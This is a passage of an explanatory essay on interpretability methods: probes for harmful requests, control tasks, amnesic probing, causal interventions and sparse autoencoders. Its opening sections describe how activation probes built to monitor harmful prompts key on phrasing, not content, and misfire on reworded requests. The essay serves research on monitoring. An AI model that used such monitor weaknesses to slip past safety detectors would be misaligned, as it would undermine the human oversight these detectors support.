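| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

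The altered requests are harmless, so the correct label for all of them is "benign". An accuracy of 24.4% therefore means the probe still flagged 75.6% of them as harmful. On a third collection, JailbreakBench, it flagged 92%. The paper is confusing on this point because, according to one passage, a probe that detected harm itself would do worse on the altered requests. That would be true only if the correct label were still "harmful", which doesn't fit the paper's discussion of the rewording experiment.

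The rewording experiment suggests that the form of the altered requests caused most of the false alarms. Rewording kept the subject the same, but the probes then recognised most of the requests as harmless. On Gemma's activations, two other kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a small neural network, also classified only 23–30% of the altered requests correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless requests with alarming words from XSTest, a collection that includes the request about the Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of them, compared with 5–21% of the requests in Dolly. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the alarming words, which is plausible. But if the XSTest requests also resemble the harmful training requests in form, that may explain some of the false alarms. Testing harmless requests with the same form but no alarming words would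 separate the two effects.

The probes' reliance on phrasing is unsurprising, because nothing in their training discouraged it. Every request in the style of AdvBench was harmful, and every harmless request came from a collection with a different style. This is like teaching someone the word "basketball" with photographs in which only the basketballs are orange. An obvious next step would be to train a probe on both the original and the altered requests and test it on new pairs. Phrasing would no longer separate the two classes, so a probe that still succeeded would have to be using the content.

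### What the models can tell when asked

These experiments show that the probes were bad detectors of harm, but the models may still represent it. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models correctly classified 99.8–100% of the requests in Alpaca and Dolly and 96.5–99.8% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench, without training on labelled examples from these collections. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can understand harmfulness and that the probes failed to use this understanding.

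As with the spam filters, the last layer must have a direction that matches the model's own answers. When the model is asked whether a request is harmful, this direction therefore separates harmful from harmless requests as well as those answers do. But the probes used activations from prompts that didn't include this question, and the model may compute whether a request is harmful only when the task requires it.

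However, Wang and colleagues report these direct answers only for ordinary collections, which word counts can also classify well. Asking the models about the altered requests and XSTest would be more informative. A model that labeled the bread and Python process requests "benign" would be doing something the probes did not.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. The altered requests lay close to the originals, and requests from unfamiliar collections formed separate clusters. This suggests that phrasing and source account for much of the variation. It doesn't rule out a smaller signal for harm, since a property can be perfectly readable from a layer while accounting for little of the variation there.

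The choice of layer made surprisingly little difference. On familiar requests, probes scored 94–98% in the first layer after the words enter the network and more than 99% in the last, so most of the information they needed was available before the model had done much processing. On unfamiliar harmful requests, probes scored 23–33% in the first layer and 34–43% in the last, so later layers helped somewhat, but scores remained low.

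A probe for harmful requests might instead detect whether the model is about to refuse, since developers usually train models to refuse such requests. To see whether this later training mattered, Wang and colleagues compared probes on three models with probes on earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. Accuracy on familiar requests was above 99% for both kinds of model. On unfamiliar harmful requests, probes on the earlier version were more accurate for Llama (46.7% against 41.7%) and Qwen (45.7% against 43.4%) and slightly less accurate for Gemma. The probes therefore didn't need a signal from refusal training. This fits the idea that they mostly detected phrasing, but it doesn't show whether a better probe would find harm and refusal in different places.

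### Probes with better training

Other researchers have had more success with more varied training data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts written by language models, in many languages and formats. Half of the prompts asked for dangerous biological information and half were harmless. The test prompts included formats not in the training data, prompts written by people, and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

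The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% as much computation as the model they monitored. One of these probes read the activations at the last token of each prompt, after an added question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The question makes the model more likely to compute the answer before the probe reads the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also recommends probes with a question in the prompt, because they need fewer examples and generalise well. It finds that asking the model directly is a reasonable baseline, but probes can do substantially better with enough training data.

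Cunningham and colleagues got better results by retraining the model's last layer as a classifier. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the model's computation. Its improvement over the linear probes shows that the activations below that layer contained useful information the probes had missed. The task was narrower than Wang and colleagues', covering only one kind of danger. A probe for a single subject can succeed partly by recognising the subject, so its score is stronger evidence that it detects harm if many of the harmless prompts are about ordinary biology. Cunningham and colleagues warn that they haven't tested their detectors against people deliberately trying to defeat them.

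Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined information from many layers instead of one. They used linear probes to choose the most informative units in each layer and trained a detector on those units. The detector substantially outperformed openly available models built to detect harmful content and generalised better to unseen datasets. Wang and colleagues' probes failed to generalise in this way, but this result shows that the failure doesn't apply to every detector that uses a model's activations.

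The units that such methods select may also do other things. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the units most important for avoiding harmful answers overlapped considerably with those most important for being helpful. Activating the shared units in the pattern produced by helpfulness training made the model less safe, while using the pattern from safety training made it less helpful. The safety units' activations could still be used to predict whether an answer would be harmful before the model wrote it.

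### Single units as detectors

The recent dispute over whether single units are interpretable matters in practice because a unit with a reliable description could detect harmful text without a trained probe. Shone and Dunlap tested this in the second part of their study. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the units, using the passages that activated each one most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and the words that the unit's output promotes.

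In general, these units detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or for text similar to a description, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over the keyword search suggests that they respond to more than a list of alarming words. The gap between them and the trained classifiers is harder to interpret, because a trained classifier can use any regularity in its examples, including phrasing unrelated to harm. This raises its score when the test examples come from the same source, and Wang and colleagues' probes would also score very well on such a test. An untrained unit cannot adapt to a collection's style, so a fairer comparison would use altered requests like the one about bread.

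Shone and Dunlap also have evidence that the units affect a model's behaviour. Adding the units' output vectors to the activations changed that behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Wang and colleagues' probes only read the activations, so they provide no evidence that what they detect affects behaviour.

### Random labels as a control

Researchers who study grammar in language models had faced similar problems years earlier. Between 2016 and 2019, they used probes to catalogue a large amount of information in the models' activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the models encoded grammar or the probes had learned it themselves.

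Their main example was a probe that reads a word's part of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. Every word in the vocabulary got one of 45 tags at random and kept it in every sentence. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a preposition. No rule of grammar can predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

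selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech almost equally well. But the large network can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

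Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. Researchers who compare layers by accuracy alone could therefore mistake a layer that preserves word identity for one that represents grammar.

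Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is the best solution to the control task, so the task is quite unlike grammar. The method also assumes that a high score on random tags comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that the probe that looked most selective in other experiments looked least selective on a control task. The activations contain each word's identity, so a probe that extracts information well may also score well on random tags.

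Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring effort instead of accuracy. They defined effort as the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short if a simple rule can read the labels off the activations, and long if it has to include a long list of memorised words. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, gives an example from Voita and Titov's results. In one layer, the probes scored 97.5% on the real grammatical tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the messages took 85 and 470 kilobits, so message length separates the two much more clearly than accuracy does.

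None of these methods would have caught the problem with the harmful requests. If each request occurs only once, a probe can't use memorised random labels to classify new requests, so it would score close to chance on the control task. Wang and colleagues' probes scored above 98% on the real labels, so they would have looked highly selective. The probes had learned a real pattern in the activations, but it reflected how the requests were phrased.

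A control for this has to account for the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different cue, position. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. One control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For harmful requests, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among requests with the same phrasing. This requires harmful and harmless examples of each phrasing, which the original collections lacked.

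### Removing a property

A probe that passes all these controls still only shows that the activations contain a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a language model uses what a probe can find. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations and then removed the direction it relied on. If w is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

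h′ = h − (h·w)w

Other directions may carry the same information, so they trained a new classifier on what remained and removed its directions too. They repeated this until a linear classifier could do almost no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

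| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
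| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, so BERT relies on something in the directions that carry that information. Removing information about where phrases start and end did not lower accuracy, although the probes could read it well (always guessing the more common answer would be right only 59% of the time).

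Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for predicting words (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with six properties a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can contain a property without needing it for the task.

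The result for grammatical relations is less clear than the large drop suggests. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. To check whether they had removed more than they intended, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its final step. For the other properties, accuracy recovered almost completely or rose above its original level. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information too.

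The information a model needs also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to repeat it, which is easy without knowing where a phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues also hid the word, as in BERT's original training. Removing information about phrase ends then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This information apparently helped BERT a little in guessing hidden words, though it was useless for repeating visible ones.

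In the corresponding experiment for harmful requests, a researcher would remove the directions that a probe uses and then ask the model which requests are harmful. With Wang and colleagues' probes, this would mostly test whether the model needs AdvBench's phrasing to tell. To learn about harm itself, the researcher would first need a probe that can distinguish harmful from harmless requests with the same phrasing, such as how to make a bomb and how to make bread.

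## Sameness: an abstract relation spread over many units

A network can have a distinct signal for a property even if no single unit stands for it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued for something like the opposite view about beliefs. They trained a small network to judge whether sentences are true and could not find a separate part of it for any one sentence. If human memory works the same way, they argued, people do not have beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word.

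### A network without separate beliefs

The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence is encoded as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

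Their argument has four steps:

1. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
2. Separate beliefs can also act separately. Suppose a butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. He may conclude that the butler is lying because of either belief or both, and there is usually a fact about which.
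3. In the network, every weight and hidden unit contributes to the answers for many sentences. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence "Dogs have fur" played a role in a particular answer.
4. If human memory consists of networks like this, nothing in it fits the ordinary idea of a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could see no feature of the units and weights that all networks storing "Dogs have fur" would share. If people stored beliefs the same way, those who believe that dogs have fur would have no psychological state in common.

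Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* rejects even that conditional claim. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday idea of tables either, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables.

Other critics, including the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and the philosopher Andy Clark, replied that patterns of activation can serve as discrete states. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. These numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space, and every sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They pointed out that you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. The network does have a lasting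 disposition to produce each pattern, but these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

The point about duration matters less for a classifier than for a theory of memory, because a signal that an email is spam only has to exist while the filter processes that email. The claim that nothing in the network can act separately matters more, but Ramsey and colleagues based it on how the weights looked. They conceded that the network might have a hidden code with separate parts, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Researchers have since developed ways to search for these codes.

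### Moving a signal from one run to another

A good test case is a relation that no single input feature reveals. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects, a, b, c and d, and must answer yes if "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false. The answer is yes for two squares followed by two stars, yes for four different shapes, and no for two squares followed by a star and a moon. If each pair independently matches half the time, yes and no remain equally likely after seeing any three of the objects.

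Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thought. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

An obvious way to solve the task is to work out whether a = b, work out whether c = d, and check whether the results agree. A network that answers every question correctly may or may not do this. To find out whether it has a separate signal for "a = b", researchers use an interchange intervention:

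1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that may carry the signal.
2. Run it on another input, called the base, but replace those activations with the ones from the source.
3. Check whether the network gives the answer that the rule predicts when "a = b" has its value from the source and "c = d" has its value from the base.

Here is an example:

| Run | a and b | c and d | Is a = b? | Is c = d? | Answer |
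|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | square, square | star, moon | yes | no | no |
| Source | circle, moon | sun, sun | no | yes | no |
| Base with the "a = b" signal from the source | square, square | star, moon | changed to no | no | should be yes |

The network outputs no on both ordinary runs, so a yes after the swap can't just be a copy of the source's output. A swap is therefore a stricter test than an ablation, which only has to make the network worse at something. If the source had started with two circles, the swap should have changed nothing, because the first pair would then match in both runs.

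Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task. If every possible swap produces the predicted answer, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network, which means changing a variable in the rule has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

### Learning where to look

Swapping units works only if the signal has some units to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two hidden units and should answer yes when its inputs p and q are both 1:

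h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, which gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, so the output is no. The source has p = 1 and q = 1, which gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is yes. If we move p from the source to the base, p and q are both 1, and the output should be yes. But if we replace only h₁ with its source value, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is still no. Replacing only h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, which is also a no.

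Neither unit holds p alone, because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. We can rotate the activations back:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

We now replace y₁ with its value from the source, keep y₂, and convert the result back into activations of the two units. The activations become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "yes".

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it. If h is a layer's activations on the base, h′ its activations on the source and R a rotation, the network continues with

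R⁻¹(Rh, with k of its coordinates taken from Rh′)

The program compares the network's answer with the rule's prediction and uses gradient descent to adjust R until the two agree as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. When k is 1, this is the same swap that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that solved the equality task perfectly, even for objects that weren't in the training data. They tested three hypotheses about what the first hidden layer contains. The table compares the learned rotation with two ways of swapping groups of ordinary units:

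| Signals swapped | Learned rotation | Best group of units in a search | Units closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a = b" and "c = d" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| "a = b" only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object a is | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These are the best results for each method, and the rotation's are the best of three runs, measured on its training data. The search for groups of units tried only neighbouring units and must have missed some better groups, since the units closest to the rotation reached 0.73 and the search found only 0.60. A more thorough search might narrow the gap, but the gap is large.

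In a layer of 16 units, one rotated coordinate for each relation was enough for an accuracy of 0.88, and two for each gave 0.97. The perfect score required eight for each, which together make up the whole layer. The layer therefore seems to represent the two relations in separate rotated coordinates, but not in separate units. Accuracy was at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two relations into an answer.

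A search this flexible might also find a signal in a network that doesn't have one. Geiger and colleagues checked this with untrained networks, which answer the equality task at chance. The method could not raise accuracy above chance in small untrained networks, and succeeded only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The result for trained networks with 16 or 32 units is therefore unlikely to come from the search alone.

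### The relation or the two objects

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the swapped activations contain the relation. They might contain a and b themselves, which later layers then compare. Moving both objects from one run to the other would have the same effect as moving the result of the comparison.

Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation within the coordinates for "a = b" to see whether any of them encoded the identity of a. Swapping those coordinates worked only 51% of the time, so they concluded that the network had learned an abstract relation and wasn't just storing the two objects.

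The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Swapping the suspected signal for "the first word entails the second" worked 100% of the time in one layer. But the second rotation could separate out the identity of a word with up to 98% accuracy, so the apparent entailment signal was actually a representation of the two words.

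I find this comparison more informative than either perfect score, because the swaps alone could not distinguish an abstract relation from its ingredients. But the conclusion about equality depends on a failed search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that more flexible methods also failed to swap the identity of *a*, although further experiments suggested that the hidden layers do contain it. The network may therefore represent that identity in a form these methods can't isolate.

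The signals for "a = b" and "c = d" are close to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues allowed for. Neither signal has units of its own, but one can change while the other stays the same, and the network's answer changes accordingly. Separate states can therefore exist in a layer where no unit or group of units appears to hold them. This doesn't show that Ramsey and colleagues' network has separate states for its sixteen sentences, because Geiger and colleagues didn't test that network, and a relation computed from the input differs from a stored fact.

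### A swap can open a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different problem. A swap may produce the predicted answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Their simplest example has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could have an effect but is always 0. Now suppose that we swap along the direction that adds h₁ and h₂, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 4, divided equally between the two units. h₁ goes from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The swap has used the variation in h₁, which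 doesn't affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally 0.

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". The answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly from a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this signal in the units of layer 8, and for another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that could have little or no effect on the model's later computations, and repeated the swap.

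| Place | What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of layer 8 | The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Units of layer 8 | The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Units of layer 8 | All the activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | The direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | The direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
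| Residual stream | All the activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average. The direction in the residual stream passes every check. The direction in layer 8 loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the swap had created a signal in layer 8 rather than revealing an existing one.

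Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with editing facts. One method changes the weights in a single layer so that a language model says, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Earlier researchers had found that such edits work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit is often nearly equivalent to a change along one direction of the activations, and that this change had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore work by opening a new route, without altering a separately stored fact. So an edit that seems to replace one belief and leave the others alone may not be evidence against Ramsey and colleagues.

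Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included all five researchers behind distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects directions that everyone accepts. They applied the test to h₃ in the network with three units. After they removed the disconnected part, a swap from 1 to 5 gave an output of only 1.8.

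This depends on Wu and colleagues having left the rest of the direction at its reduced length. If we restore it to length 1, as in an ordinary swap, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. With either calculation, the test fails to single out h₃ in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves called the distinction between the network's directions artificial, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the misleading direction and h₃.

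The evidence from GPT-2 is more important, but the two groups disagree about how to measure success there. The direction in layer 8 changed at most 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. By comparison, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reached around 85% accuracy when it applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that changed answers are too strict a measure for one part of a model, because three parts that each shifted the preference by half would together change the answer.

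Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because a route that a swap can open is a real feature of the network. They are right, but such a route shows what the network could do, and someone who wants to know whether GPT-2 uses layer 8 to keep track of names needs to know what it does on ordinary sentences. A simple check is to swap the whole layer. If that has no effect but swapping one direction within it does, the information probably doesn't normally travel along that direction. This inference may not hold if the layer has two signals that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely to be common.

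### Matching any network to any algorithm

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general definition of causal abstraction, which lets a researcher transform the activations with any invertible function, not only a rotation. This would help if a network stored "a = b" in a curved or folded pattern that no rotation can isolate.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test trivial. With no restriction on the function, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

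- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible answer.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the function itself can determine whether a = b, even if the network never compares them. Every input produces different activations in the hidden layer, so the function can act as a table that lists whether a = b for each set of activations, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it only has to convert the new coordinates into activations that lead to the required answer.

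Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. They repeated the equality task with both rotations and a more flexible function, a reversible neural network. With rotations, they saw the same steep drop in the later layers as Geiger and colleagues. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it was over 80% even for untrained networks, which can't do the task.

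They also matched a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John to language models from the Pythia family. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size they tried. It also worked, though less well, for the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. Matching with a rotation was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance.

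Researchers who use this test therefore have to choose how flexible a function to allow, as they do with probes. A rotation may miss a signal the network uses, while a more flexible function may find one the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations for the names task but say they can't justify this formally.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the equality task that stores only a and leaves everything else to the last step. The theorem covers this algorithm, but accuracy stayed at about 50%. In the names task, the match failed on names that weren't in the training data, because a function that works like a table has no entries for them.

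*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network. This can be harmless, as in Geiger and colleagues' table, where the algorithm with both relations scored 1.00 and the one with only "a = b" scored 0.99. The second is just a less detailed description of the first. The problem is more serious if the algorithms make different predictions about new cases.

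### Which matches are informative

The worry about triviality predates these methods. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if running a program is defined loosely enough, nearly any physical system runs any program. A common answer was to require that the parts of the system affect one another as the parts of the program do. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it holds even with this requirement.

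They give an example of a circuit that seems to solve the equality task in the wrong way. It has one element for "a = b" and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects, but none that compares c with d. However, c = d is true exactly when the two elements have the same value, so a function can construct a "c = d" variable from them. Suppose that a = b and the final answer is no, so c and d differ. If we set the constructed variable to "same" and convert back to the original elements, the final answer becomes yes, as it should under the task's rule. Every such swap works. A rotation would not find this variable, since it isn't a weighted sum of the two elements.

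Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the rule, because the constructed variables can be used to fully control its answers. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new cases, since we rarely want to understand only the ones we have already observed.

Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and with smiling or frowning faces. If the child has a general signal for sameness, that signal should also work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the signal was at most for sameness of shapes and faces. Likewise, a match in a network is informative if the signal found on one set of objects has the right value on objects not used in the search, without anyone adjusting the function.

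This gives rotations some support, because a direction that later layers can read directly is more likely to be part of how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that signals found this way help predict how language models will do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. But they don't think rotations are right for every system. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, and no rotation can separate the two. The best restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

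Whether a network has made a mistake also depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. Suppose a network follows the equality rule except that it treats one particular circle and oval as the same. We could say that its sameness signal is wrong about this pair, which would meet Harding's requirement that a representation can misrepresent. But a rule with an exception for this pair would match the network perfectly, and under that rule the network has made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler rule may still be the better explanation, for instance because it is more useful for prediction or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

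## Scam emails and first letters: features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a very long list. People then name the features by looking at what activates them. Unlike TCAV, this method needs no example photographs of a concept, and unlike distributed alignment search, it needs no rule for the network to follow. Researchers turned to it because superposition would make single units hard to read. The result is a numbered feature with a name such as "scam emails", even if the network has no unit for scams. The autoencoder may have found that feature in the network or created it.

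### How the autoencoder builds its list

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their autoencoder receives the vector x of a layer's activations and tries to reproduce it in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for every feature on the list:

f₁ = max(0, w₁·x + b₁), and likewise for f₂, f₃ and the rest

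The decoder has a direction d for each feature, and rebuilds the vector by adding the directions of the active ones to a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the average of this loss over a large number of activation vectors:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each feature's activation and is weighted by λ. It includes the length |d| because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

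Suppose a layer has two units and its activations are often (3, 4). Two features that each copy one unit can rebuild this vector with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. One feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. So the penalty favours features that match common directions in the activations, whether or not those directions line up with single units.

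Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to train the language model itself to have a separate unit for each feature, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one unit to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, single units still responded to several things. To explain this, they consider a unit that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit is on in only one situation, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training to reduce the error pushes the unit towards responding to two situations.

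They therefore trained autoencoders on the finished model without changing it. The model's hidden layer had 512 units, and the lists had between 512 and 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues used lists of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for the residual stream halfway through Claude. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

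Most of these features were not copies of units. For 82% of the sampled features, no unit in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog post, objects that 0.3 is a very high threshold, because unrelated random signals in a simulation stayed below 0.02. Both points seem right to me. A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, but a unit with that correlation accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature, which is too little for the unit to replace the feature.

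### Naming a feature

At first, a feature is identified only by its number on the list. To name it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The research group EleutherAI has the model list a few interesting tokens, describe what the texts share, list the words that the feature makes more likely, and then write an explanation.

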